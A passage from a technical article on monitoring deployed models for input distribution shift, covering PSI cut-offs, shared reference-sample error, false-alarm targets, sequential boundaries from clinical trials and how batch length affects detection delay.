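A chi-squared variable's average equals its degrees of freedom. With ten bins, a large reference sample and n = 50, the average PSI is therefore 9/50 = 0.18, just below the cut-off. A single feature's PSI exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time. The table extends the calculation to a monitor with 14 independent features that raises an alarm if any feature's PSI exceeds 0.2. The last column gives the results of Singh's simulation, which also monitored 14 features.

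| Batch size | One feature above 0.2 | Any of 14 above 0.2 | Predicted alarm days in 30 | Singh's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 99.8% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 22% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | under 0.01 | 1.6 |

The formula explains the daily alarms at n = 50 but predicts far fewer alarms than Singh found with larger batches. Sparse bins are the most likely reason. A bin with 1% of the reference data will be empty in more than a third of batches of 100. An empty bin makes PSI infinite, and programs that replace the zero with a tiny number still get a large value. Even without sparse bins, the formula predicts too few alarms for small batches. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bins and n = 50, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches, while the formula gives 18.7%.

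Singh's other numbers may be unreliable. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables don't show this. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. And 14 independent KS tests at an uncorrected α of 0.05 should raise at least one false alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but Singh reports 0.4 days or fewer. The KS alarm rule was probably different from the one in the paper. The PSI result at n = 50 is more believable because the theory independently predicts it.

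A fixed cut-off fails on large batches too. If the scores follow a normal distribution and their mean moves by δ standard deviations, the true PSI is about δ². At 1,000 requests an hour, a cut-off of 0.2 would therefore miss most shifts smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, although the test on means usually detects a shift of 0.1. With no shift, PSI tends to decrease as the sample size grows, although Minitab's documentation states that it tends to increase.

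Operators who want to keep PSI can calculate a cut-off for their batch size. For ten bins, a large reference and α = 0.05, the cut-off is approximately 16.9/n for a batch of n records, or 0.34 for 50 records and 0.017 for 1,000. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend relying on this approximation only if both samples contain at least 400 records, every bin has an expected count of at least five and no bin is empty. Otherwise, a permutation test works for PSI as it does for any other distance. If the reference shares are known almost exactly, operators can also draw a few thousand artificial batches from them, compute PSI for each and use the 95th percentile as the cut-off, as du Pisanie and colleagues do.

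### One reference sample for every batch

Each test described so far can have the right false-alarm probability when run once and still give misleading results when operators repeat it, because every comparison includes the same sampling error from the reference sample.

For a difference in means, the size of this effect is easy to work out. If single scores have variance 1, the difference between a batch mean and the reference mean has variance 1/n + 1/m. Two separate batches have nothing in common except the reference, which contributes a covariance of 1/m. The correlation between their statistics is therefore

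(1/m)/(1/n + 1/m) = n/(n + m).

When the reference sample is the same size as the batch, the correlation is 0.5. For batches of 1,000, it falls to 0.2 with 4,000 reference requests and to 0.05 with 20,000.

Suppose the operators in the example kept only 1,000 reference requests and ran the hourly test at α = 0.05, with a threshold that allows for sampling error in both the reference and the batch. If the reference mean matched the true mean, they would get a false alarm in 0.6% of hours. If it were two standard errors off, and about one reference sample in twenty is at least that far off, they would get one in 22% of hours. The average over all reference samples is 5%, but the operators have only one sample and can't tell from its size how close its mean is to the true mean. With 20,000 reference requests, the false alarm rates in the same two cases are 4.5% and 6.6%.

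Permutation makes each p-value valid separately, but it doesn't remove the error they share from the reference sample. Factory control charts have the same weakness. In simulations, *Optimized control charts using indifference regions* finds that the average time to a false alarm varies much more from one chart to another when engineers set the charts up from few observations. The practical remedy is to use a reference sample many times larger than the batch. Twenty times is a reasonable minimum for the example, and the operators' actual reference is larger than that.

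### Differences too small to matter

Collecting more data reduces sampling error but makes alarms over trivial differences more likely. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now, with 100,000 records in each sample. Their KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%. That calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for the sampling error of the first 100,000 records raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level.

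Such differences also appear in carefully prepared data. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as random draws from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The paper's check for harmful shifts classed this one as harmless.

One response is to judge the size of the difference and ignore the p-value. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size, a weighted average of the changes in each category, and treat values above 0.1 as important. The bank's change has an effect size of only 0.01. But a fixed cut-off for an effect size has the same defect as one for PSI. With ten equal categories and batches of 50, the average effect size is 0.11, above the cut-off, even when nothing has shifted.

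A better approach is to state a tolerance and test whether the shift exceeds it. If the operators in the example can accept any change in the mean of up to 0.05, they should raise an alarm only when the batch mean is further from 0 than

0.05 + 1.645 × 1/√n.

The second term allows for noise and keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 5% for any shift within the tolerance. For a daily batch of 24,000, the threshold is 0.061. The ordinary daily test flags a shift of 0.02 on 87% of days. With this threshold, such a shift almost never causes an alarm, but a shift of 0.1 still causes one practically every day. For an hourly batch of 1,000, the threshold is 0.102, and power against a shift of 0.1 drops from 89% to 47%.

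Potgieter and colleagues do the same for categories. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share, and the test compares a chi-squared statistic with the values it could take under the worst acceptable shift. With ten equal bins, a daily batch of 24,000 and a δ of one percentage point, the threshold at α = 0.05 rises from 16.9 to about 303.

Their advice on choosing δ is less convincing. To keep the approximation accurate, they tie δ to the sampling error of the category shares, so the tolerance shrinks as the batch grows. With 10,000 records in 20 equal categories, their δ allows a change of only 0.15 percentage points, and larger batches would bring back the alarms over trivial changes that the tolerance was meant to prevent. The tolerance should depend on how much the inputs can change before the model's answers get worse, which doesn't depend on batch size.

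*Optimized control charts using indifference regions* adds a second limit. A shift below the first limit is acceptable, and operators want a quick alarm for a shift above the second. They don't mind whether the chart raises an alarm for a shift between the two. An international standard for control charts (ISO 7870-3) uses the same three ranges.

At 1,000 requests an hour, the operators in the example don't yet need a tolerance, because the ordinary hourly test at α = 0.05 flags a shift of 0.02 in only about 10% of hours. A stricter α will reduce that further. They would need a tolerance if they added a daily test.

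## Setting a false-alarm target and a threshold for each batch

Most of the calculations so far used α = 0.05, a convention from single experiments. A monitor runs for months or years, so its operators should work out α from the number of false alarms they can accept over that time. They can state this limit in at least three ways, which lead to very different thresholds.

### Three targets

Let τ be the number of the batch that raises the first alarm, with τ = ∞ if there is none, and let b be the length of a batch. The table defines each target for a stream with no shift.

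| What the operators limit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm within K batches | P(τ ≤ K) ≤ δ | At most 5% in the next 100 days |
| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | P(τ < ∞) ≤ δ | At most 5%, however long the monitor runs |
| Mean time to false alarm | b × E[τ] ≥ T₀ | At least 100 days on average |

A fixed horizon of K batches suits a deployment with a known end, such as a pilot or a model that operators will replace in 100 days. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, argue that real horizons are often finite and that users may care more about the chance of any false alarm before the end than about the average time until one occurs.

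In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) recommend limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm on a stream with no fixed end if such an alarm would have unacceptable consequences. This might apply to an alarm that automatically takes a hospital's model out of service. They consider the mean time to a false alarm suitable when users can tolerate an occasional one. The mean time therefore suits the example stream, where an alarm leads to an investigation and the operators accept one unnecessary investigation per 100 days.

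A monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm is certain to raise a false alarm eventually if the inputs never shift. If the chance of ever raising one is only 5%, about 95 of every 100 such monitors running without a shift never raise an alarm, so the mean time is infinite. Formally, if τ is the time to the first false alarm, then E[τ] ≥ n × P(τ > n) ≥ 0.95n for every n. The same argument applies to any chance below 100%. Operators who choose a mean time of 100 days are therefore accepting that there will be false alarms.

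Bhattacharyya and Ramdas warn that a long mean time can also hide early alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm on day 1 half the time, and on day 199 otherwise, has a mean time of 100 days. One safeguard is to limit the chance of a false alarm in every window of m consecutive observations, given no earlier alarm. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) cites a 1998 result by Lai that, for a suitable m, this requirement is stricter than one on the mean time. If all batches are independent and have the same level, the chance is the same in every window, so the problem doesn't arise.

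### Thresholds for a fixed horizon

The simplest way to limit the chance of a false alarm within K batches is a Bonferroni correction:

α = δ/K.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so K tests at δ/K have a total chance of at most δ. This holds however the tests depend on one another. If they are independent, the Šidák correction gives the exact level:

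α = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K).

Suppose the operators in the example test once a day for 100 days and accept a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Bonferroni gives a daily level of 0.0005 and Šidák gives 0.000513. If the batches are independent, the Bonferroni level gives a 4.9% chance of a false alarm over the 100 days instead of 5%. This difference is small and Bonferroni doesn't require independence, so it is the better default for separate batches.

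The choice of target affects power much more. If the operators watch only for a rise in the scores, a daily level of 0.0005 puts the threshold at 3.29 standard errors above 0. The standard error of a daily mean of 24,000 scores is 0.0065, so this test has 42% power against a shift of 0.02. A daily level of 0.01, which gives a mean time of 100 days between false alarms, lowers the threshold to 2.33 standard errors and raises the power to 78%. Allowing at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 100 days requires a daily level 20 times stricter than allowing one false alarm in 100 days on average, though the two targets may sound similar.

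### A constant level for a mean time

For a mean time T₀, the operators give every batch the same level:

α = b/T₀.

If the batches are independent, the number of batches up to the first false alarm has a geometric distribution with mean 1/α. The average wait is therefore T₀ when α equals the batch length divided by T₀. In the example, the target of 2,400 hours gives α = 24/2,400 = 0.01 for daily batches and 1/2,400, or about 0.0004, for hourly ones. With a two-sided test, the operators would raise an alarm when the mean is more than 0.017 from 0 for daily batches, or more than 0.112 from 0 for hourly ones.

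A level chosen without accounting for b can sound strict and still give frequent false alarms. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that takes 30 groups of measurements per hour. At that rate, the usual three-standard-deviation limits give a false alarm every 12.3 hours on average. A target of one false alarm per 2,400 hours would require a level of 1/72,000.

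The rule also works for batches with a fixed number of inputs, if each batch's level is proportional to the time it covers. The expected number of false alarms per hour then stays constant. In the version of the example where traffic rises and falls, a batch of 1,000 inputs that takes ten hours to fill at night would get a level of 10/2,400, and one that fills in 32 minutes would get about 0.53/2,400.

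With daily batches at α = 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% within 10 days, 50% within 69 days and 63% within 100 days. An early false alarm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is wrong.

*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a method for monitoring blood potassium in patients who have had a heart attack. With a mean time to false alarm of about 180 measurements, the chance of a false alarm within the first 60 is 28%. A higher threshold cuts that chance to 5% and raises the mean time to about 1,203 measurements. In general, limiting the chance of a false alarm over K batches to a small value δ requires a mean time to false alarm of about K/δ batches.

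Operators usually keep monitoring after a false alarm, so they also need to know how many more to expect. Nguyen and Wang show that the average time until the kth false alarm is at least k/α batches, under the same condition that gives 1/α for the first. With one batch a day and α = 0.01, operators should plan for three or four unnecessary investigations a year.

The condition is that each batch's chance of a false alarm is at most α, given everything that came before it. The reference sample's own error can push that chance above α in every batch. This can happen even if each p-value depends only on the reference sample and its own batch, and the batches are independent once the reference sample is fixed, so these assumptions are not enough to meet the condition, as Nguyen and Wang claim they are. The guarantee of T₀ holds only as an average over possible reference samples. Suppose the reference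 sample is 20 times the size of a daily batch and α = 0.01. The mean time to a false alarm is about 120 days if the reference mean is exactly right, but only 66 days if it is two standard errors off.

Traffic that is correlated from day to day can also violate the condition. If each p-value is still valid on its own, the operators can use Nguyen and Wang's weaker guarantee of (1 + 1/α)/2 batches. To guarantee 100 days this way, they need α = 1/199, about half the usual level.

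With sliding windows, b/T₀ gives the wrong level because successive tests share most of their data. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) explains that a detector using one threshold throughout usually can't raise an alarm until the first window is full. False alarms are then unusually likely until the window has been replaced once, and unusually rare afterwards. The actual mean time to a false alarm can be much longer than the operators intended, which delays the detection of real shifts.

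To fix this, they simulate the monitor on data drawn from the reference sample and set a separate threshold for each early test. They choose each threshold so that simulated runs with no false alarm so far have a chance α of one at that test. For a window of W inputs, the thresholds change over the first W tests and then stay constant. The wait until a false alarm is again geometric, so an alarm means the same thing whenever it comes.

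### A budget for an endless stream

A constant level cannot limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because that chance approaches 100% as the number of tests grows. The operators need levels that shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within a budget δ. A common choice for batch i is

αᵢ = 6δ/(π²i²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these levels add up to δ. As with Bonferroni, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ.

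The table shows a 5% budget applied to the daily batches in the example, again with tests only for a rise in the scores. The last column gives the power to detect a shift of 0.02. At the constant level of 0.01, that power is 78% every day.

| Day | Level for that day | Threshold in standard errors | Power against a shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 3.4 | 37% |
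| 30 | 0.00003 | 4.0 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 365 | 0.0000002 | 5.0 | 3% |

The monitor is most sensitive on its first day, when the model is new and its inputs have had little time to change. By day 10 it has used 94% of the false-alarm budget. A large shift of 0.1 would still be obvious in a daily batch after a year, but hourly batches contain less data. After 100 days of hourly tests, each test has about a 0.5% chance of detecting a shift of that size, compared with 43% at the constant level of 1/2,400.

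A different formula could slow this decline but not prevent it. If the batches are independent, the chance of never raising a false alarm is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…. This product stays above zero only if the levels have a finite sum. The levels must therefore approach zero, so a test on a single batch of fixed size eventually loses nearly all its power against any given shift.

Monitors that add up evidence from many batches lose much less. Huang and Veeravalli study a CUSUM whose threshold after n observations is log(ζ(r)nʳ/δ), where r is any number above 1 and ζ(r) is the sum of 1/iʳ over all positive whole numbers i. With r = 2, the threshold is the logarithm of 1/αₙ for the budget above. This threshold also rises without limit, but after a shift the CUSUM can keep adding evidence until it crosses the threshold, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. They also prove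 that the delay must grow at least logarithmically for any detector that keeps the false-alarm chance below a fixed limit as the horizon grows.

A budget covers only the first false alarm. If the operators investigate, find nothing and restart the monitor with a new 5% budget, the chance of another false alarm is again up to 5%. If they expect to restart the monitor many times, it is easier to plan using a mean time to a false alarm.

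### A simulation of uncorrected and corrected limits

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) use labels to monitor a model's error rate. They compute a lower confidence bound, which the true error rate should exceed with high probability, and raise an alarm when even this bound is unacceptably high. In an appendix, they show what happens when operators repeatedly check an ordinary bound.

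One simulation used yes-or-no outcomes with a true mean of 0.6 and allowed a 10% chance of error. The ordinary lower bound is the average so far minus 1.28 standard errors. It fails if it rises above 0.6, which corresponds to a false alarm. Checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance, the bound kept to the 10% limit. It was then rechecked as data arrived in each of 1,000 sequences of 1,000 outcomes. The share of sequences in which it had failed at least once quickly passed 10%. A bound based on betting, a method designed for continuous checking, stayed within the limit in both tests.

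Podkopaev and Ramdas next corrected the ordinary bound for repeated checks, made after every 25 outcomes. They tried giving check i an error level of 6δ/(π²i²), and also δ/2ⁱ, which halves at each check. Both keep the total chance of error within 10%, but they make the bound much looser. The table shows how far below the average each bound lies, calculated from the formulas for this set-up.

| Outcomes so far | Uncorrected | 6δ/(π²i²) | δ/2ⁱ |
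|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (check 10) | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 (check 40) | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.114 |

With the halving budget, the bound hardly tightens between 250 and 1,000 outcomes because the levels shrink fast enough to cancel the benefit of the extra data. In the simulation, the betting bound was tighter than both corrected bounds at every sample size. When Podkopaev and Ramdas checked after every outcome instead of after every 25, the ordinary bound with the 6δ/(π²i²) budget was again much looser than the betting bound.

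These results come from a single simple distribution and concern checks on accumulating data, where Bonferroni doesn't account for the overlap between neighbouring checks. On separate, independent batches, Bonferroni is only slightly conservative, as the comparison with Šidák showed. But an operator who tests each batch alone loses the evidence in earlier batches.

### Retesting all the data so far

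Including earlier batches in a test helps detect a shift that has been present throughout, but can hide one that has just begun. Suppose a small shift of 0.005 is present from the first day. A two-sided test on each new daily batch at α = 0.01 has only 4% power, but after 30 days the mean of all the scores will be about 4.2 standard errors from 0, which is strong evidence of a shift. If instead a shift of 0.02 begins on day 61, that day's mean will be about 3.1 standard errors from 0, but the mean of all 61 days will be only 0.4 standard errors away, because 60 normal days dilute the change.

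Retesting everything therefore suits a pilot or the launch of a new version, when operators want to know whether the inputs have differed from the reference sample since the start. Clinical trials have the same structure, because a treatment that works should work from the first patient. Medical statisticians have developed thresholds for this case, called group-sequential boundaries.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reported a survey in which 33 of 40 cancer researchers had analysed results while their trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock calculated that repeatedly testing accumulating data at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive after 5 tests, 19% after 10, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

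Pocock's correction uses the same stricter level at every test, chosen so that the overall chance of a false alarm is 5%. For 10 tests the level is 0.0106, about twice the Bonferroni level of 0.005, and for 20 tests it is 0.0075, three times Bonferroni's 0.0025. The levels are higher than Bonferroni's because Pocock's correction accounts for the data that the tests share. Pocock applied the method to a lymphoma trial with five analyses, each at a level of 0.0158. The last analysis gave a p-value of about 0.04, which would have been significant in a single test, but under the corrected rule Pocock judged the difference interesting but inconclusive.

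O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, give the formulas for both. With K equally spaced analyses, Pocock's threshold is a constant number of standard errors, while O'Brien and Fleming's at analysis k is a constant times √(K/k). For five analyses and a total two-sided error of 5%, the thresholds in standard errors are:

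| Analysis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

O'Brien and Fleming's last threshold is close to the 1.96 of a single test, so the early analyses reduce power at the end only slightly. Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but usually needs a larger maximum sample. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzes a myeloma trial and finds that the Pocock-type design required 838 patients and the O'Brien–Fleming-type design required 702.

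The choice between Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries depends on how urgently the researchers need to know. The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, uses both. For signs of harm, it sets Pocock-type thresholds of about 2.37 standard errors after 25%, 50% and 75% of enrolment. For signs of benefit, it sets O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 at the same points. Operators launching a model could likewise use a Pocock boundary if an early shift would be dangerous, or an O'Brien–Fleming boundary if they mainly want a reliable verdict at the end of the pilot.

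Both original methods require the researchers to fix the number and spacing of the analyses in advance. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction by fixing only how much of the total error the researchers may have spent by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. Their versions of the two boundaries allow a cumulative error of

- Pocock type: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t)),

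where α is now the total error for the whole trial, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. In a one-sided trial with a total error of 2.5%, the Pocock type has spent about 1.5% halfway through and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 0.15%. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, point out that an analysis planned for 50% of the data can then take place at 53%. The researchers simply calculate the threshold for the data they have.

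All these methods still need a planned total to define the fraction t, but an endless stream has no final analysis. The operators could divide the stream into 100-day periods and give each a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a shift that began late in a period would be diluted as described above.

Ackerman and colleagues use a change point model, which avoids both problems. After each new input, it splits the data so far into "before" and "after" at every possible point, compares the two parts and keeps the largest difference. Because it checks late splits too, a long normal period doesn't hide a recent shift. The threshold rises over time so that, if there has been no alarm yet, the chance of a false alarm at the next input is always α. The mean time to a false alarm is therefore finite, at 1/α inputs. For the example stream, α would have to be 1 in 2.4 million, and the number of splits to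 check would grow with every request.

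## How batch length affects detection delay

A long batch gives each test more data but delays the result. Short batches give results sooner but require more tests, so each test needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at the same rate.

To compare batch lengths fairly, operators have to hold the mean time to false alarm fixed. In Singh's simulation, the PSI cut-off that caused daily false alarms with batches of 50 caused none with batches of 300. If operators used that cut-off for both lengths, any difference in detection speed would mostly reflect the difference in false-alarm rates.

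### The delay formula

Let b be the batch length in hours and p the power on a batch that falls entirely after the shift began. If the shift begins at the start of a batch, each batch from then on has a chance p of raising the alarm, so the alarm takes 1/p batches on average, and the average delay is b/p.

Most shifts begin partway through a batch. If every starting moment is equally likely, the current batch has b/2 hours left on average. It contains a mixture of normal and shifted inputs, so the test has less power on it. Call the average power on this mixed batch q. With probability 1 − q it raises no alarm, and the operators then need another 1/p batches on average. Therefore

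average delay = b/2 + (1 − q) × b/p.

The formula assumes that the operators test each batch alone and that batches are independent.

For the example stream of 1,000 requests an hour, suppose the operators watch only for a rise in the mean score and know the reference mean exactly. To get one false alarm per 2,400 hours, they test each batch at a level of b/2,400. The calculation for six-hour batches and a shift of 0.05 standard deviations goes as follows:

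1. A batch contains 6,000 requests, so its mean has a standard error of 1/√6,000, or 0.0129.
2. The level is 6/2,400 = 0.0025, which puts the threshold 2.81 standard errors above 0.
3. The shift equals 3.87 standard errors. The power on a fully shifted batch is p = Φ(3.87 − 2.81), or 86%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. If only a fraction u of the batch comes after the shift began, its mean moves by 3.87u standard errors, and the power is Φ(3.87u − 2.81). For a half-shifted batch this is 19%. The average over all values of u from 0 to 1 is q = 29%.
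5. The average delay is 3 + 0.71 × 6/0.86, or 7.9 hours.

The table gives the average delay in hours for four batch lengths and three sizes of shift.

| Batch length | Level per batch | Shift of 0.02 | Shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0004 | 296 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 hours | 0.0025 | 59 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 hours | 0.01 | 34 | 19 | 14 |
| 168 hours | 0.07 | 115 | 96 | 87 |

Hourly batches detect the largest shift almost at once but take more than 12 days to detect the smallest. A shift of 0.02 moves an hourly mean by only 0.63 standard errors, and the alarm threshold is 3.34 standard errors from the original mean, so each test has a 0.3% chance of an alarm. Weekly batches have nearly 100% power against all three shifts, but even an obvious fault goes unreported until the week ends.

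Power alone is therefore a poor guide to batch length. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran several detectors on aerial photographs in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection rates generally rose with window size, though one detector did well even with 16 images. They also timed the detectors' computations but left out the time needed to collect the images, which depends on the application, and they caution that users have to add it. The example stream delivers 64 requests in under four minutes, but a drone that takes one photograph a minute would need more than an hour to collect 64 images.

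### Choosing the length

For a shift of 0.05, batches of about 4.6 hours give the shortest average delay, 7.6 hours. The exact length matters little, since any length from three to eight hours keeps the average delay to about nine hours or less. Four-hour and six-hour batches, which both divide the day evenly, give average delays of 7.7 and 7.9 hours.

The best batch length depends heavily on the size of the shift. For a shift of 0.02, it is about 19 hours and gives a detection delay of 33 hours. For a shift of 0.2, it is about 27 minutes and gives a delay of 42 minutes.

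Operators should therefore decide on the smallest shift that matters and choose the batch length that detects it fastest. Designing for the smallest shift is safer because long batches still detect large shifts after a moderate wait. Daily batches take 14 hours instead of one to detect a shift of 0.2, while hourly batches take 296 hours instead of 34 to detect a shift of 0.02. If a large shift would do serious damage within hours, even 14 hours may be too long.

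At the best batch length, the test has between 63% and 75% power against each of these three shifts. A convenient rule is to lengthen the batch until the power against the smallest important shift reaches about 70%. This is lower than the 80% or 90% that people usually want for a one-off experiment, because a monitor that misses a shift in one batch can still catch it in the next.

Quality engineers have long worked on this trade-off. Weiler (1952), in *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean*, weighed small, frequent samples against large, infrequent ones and derived a formula for the size that detects a given change with the least inspection. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes*, give a more recent rule for monitoring how several measurements vary together. The user picks a change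 worth detecting and estimates the power π for each candidate window of k observations. The number of windows needed to detect the change with probability β is

m = log(1 − β)/log(1 − π), rounded up,

and the user chooses the window with the smallest k × m.

Çadırcı and Singull describe this as minimising the expected delay, but k × m is the time needed to reach a chosen chance of detection, and it leaves out the batch in which the shift begins. If β is 90%, their rule gives batches of about 6.6 hours for a shift of 0.05 in the example, because that is the shortest length with 90% power. The average delay would be only slightly longer than with the length that minimises it.

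Their simulation provides a rough check on the b/p part of the delay formula. In one scenario, a test on windows of b = 50 observations had power p = 24.4%, so b/p predicts a delay of 205 observations. The simulated average was 210.5, and the test detected the change in 98% of runs.

Operators who care about both small and large shifts can run two batch lengths side by side. Çadırcı and Singull divide the false-alarm allowance among the window lengths. In the example, the operators could test hourly batches at 1/4,800 and daily batches at 0.005, so each set of tests produces one false alarm per 4,800 hours on average. Together they meet the target of about one per 2,400 hours. The average delay would be at most 38 hours for a shift of 0.02, 20 hours for 0.05 and 1.1 hours for 0.2. Compared with using only daily batches, the operators would detect the smallest shift up to four hours later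 and the largest nearly 13 hours sooner.

### Traffic volume and the false-alarm target

A stream with more traffic fills a batch sooner, so its operators can use shorter batches. The table gives the best batch length for detecting a shift of 0.05 at three traffic levels, with one false alarm per 2,400 hours at each level.

| Requests per hour | Best batch length | Requests in the batch | Average delay |
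|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 hours | 2,700 | 47 hours |
| 1,000 | 4.6 hours | 4,600 | 7.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 40 minutes | 6,600 | 64 minutes |

Ten times as much traffic shortens the best batch by a factor of six or seven. The reduction is less than tenfold because shorter batches mean more tests in the same 2,400 hours, so each test needs a stricter threshold and more requests to meet it. A batch size that works well on one stream may therefore be wrong for another, even for detecting the same shift.

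Reducing the number of false alarms has a milder effect. If the operators in the example accepted only a tenth as many, or one per 24,000 hours, the best batch length for a shift of 0.05 would rise from 4.6 to 6.6 hours and the delay from 7.6 to 10.6 hours.

Operators of a low-traffic stream have less room to reduce the delay. At 100 requests an hour, no batch length brings the average delay for a shift of 0.05 below 47 hours if they test each batch alone. To detect the shift sooner, they need to use a more powerful test, accept more false alarms or combine evidence from several batches.

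### Gradual shifts

The calculations so far assume that the mean jumps to a new value and stays there. Many real shifts build up slowly, for example as a model attracts a different mix of users. If the mean score in the example rises by 0.001 every hour, the average delay from the start of the rise is 53 hours with hourly batches, 35 with six-hour batches, 34 with twelve-hour batches, 39 with daily batches and 116 with weekly ones.

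Hourly batches are slow to detect the shift because it is small at first, and each hourly test has almost no power against it. Very long batches are also slow, because they average the latest, most shifted inputs with earlier ones. If the shift grows ten times more slowly, longer batches work better by comparison. Detection then takes 273 hours on average with hourly batches, 134 with daily batches, 131 with two-day batches and 186 with weekly batches.

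In an image-classification experiment, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitored a model's errors using a few true labels and many predicted ones. They similarly found that shorter windows gave faster alarms for abrupt changes and longer windows did better for gradual ones, though the method was not very sensitive to window length. They chose a moderate window of 60 time steps.

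A slow drift also gives operators more time to respond. When the twelve-hour monitor raises its alarm, the mean has risen by only about 0.034 on average. If the smallest shift that matters is 0.05, operators can tolerate this 34-hour delay, but the same delay would be harmful after a sudden large shift.

### Shifts that end before the batch does

A temporary shift may disappear before the operators have collected enough shifted data to detect it. The chance of detecting it at all then matters more than the average delay. Suppose the mean rises by 0.05 for six hours, starting at a random moment, and then returns to normal. With each batch still tested at b/2,400, the chance that at least one affected batch raises an alarm is:

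| Batch length | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% |
| 4 hours | 57% |
| 6 hours | 57% |
| 24 hours | 32% |
| 168 hours | 23% |

Hourly tests have too little power, and daily tests dilute six shifted hours with 18 normal ones. A weekly test at this level raises a false alarm in 7% of normal weeks, so the weekly figure is less useful than it looks. Batches about as long as the shift do best, but a six-hour shift usually straddles two six-hour batches, so their chance of detecting it is well below the 86% power they have on a fully shifted batch.

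A sliding window avoids that problem by testing after each new input. One version, the finite moving average, adds up the evidence from the last M inputs and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) sets the window equal to the signal's duration and says this procedure should come close to the highest possible chance of detection.

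Operators seldom know in advance how long a fault will last. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the moving average seems sensitive to a mismatch between the window length and the duration of the change. When several durations are possible, *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) derives a lower bound on the chance of detection for windows no longer than the shortest one. If the window is longer, the shortest changes become the worst case, because a window covering them always includes normal data too.

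Operators who need to catch short faults should base the batch length on the shortest fault that would do real harm. They may also need a separate, longer batch for small, lasting shifts, because a batch suited to a one-hour fault has little power to detect them.

Sampling only part of the traffic makes short faults easier to miss. *A New Perspective on the Fundamental Concept of Rational Subgroups* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 2006) compared taking a whole sample at the end of each interval with spreading it over the interval. If a shift lasts, a sample taken at the end is more likely to fall entirely after the shift began, but it can miss a shift that starts and ends earlier in the interval. Reynolds and Stoumbos concluded that, for charts that test each sample alone, the choice depends on how much the user cares about such brief shifts.

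### Groups or single observations

Researchers in quality control have asked whether to group observations at all. The answer depends mainly on whether the chart uses past data. Shewhart charts test each sample alone, while CUSUM and exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) charts combine each new sample with earlier data. EWMA does this by averaging all the data so far, with the most weight on the latest.

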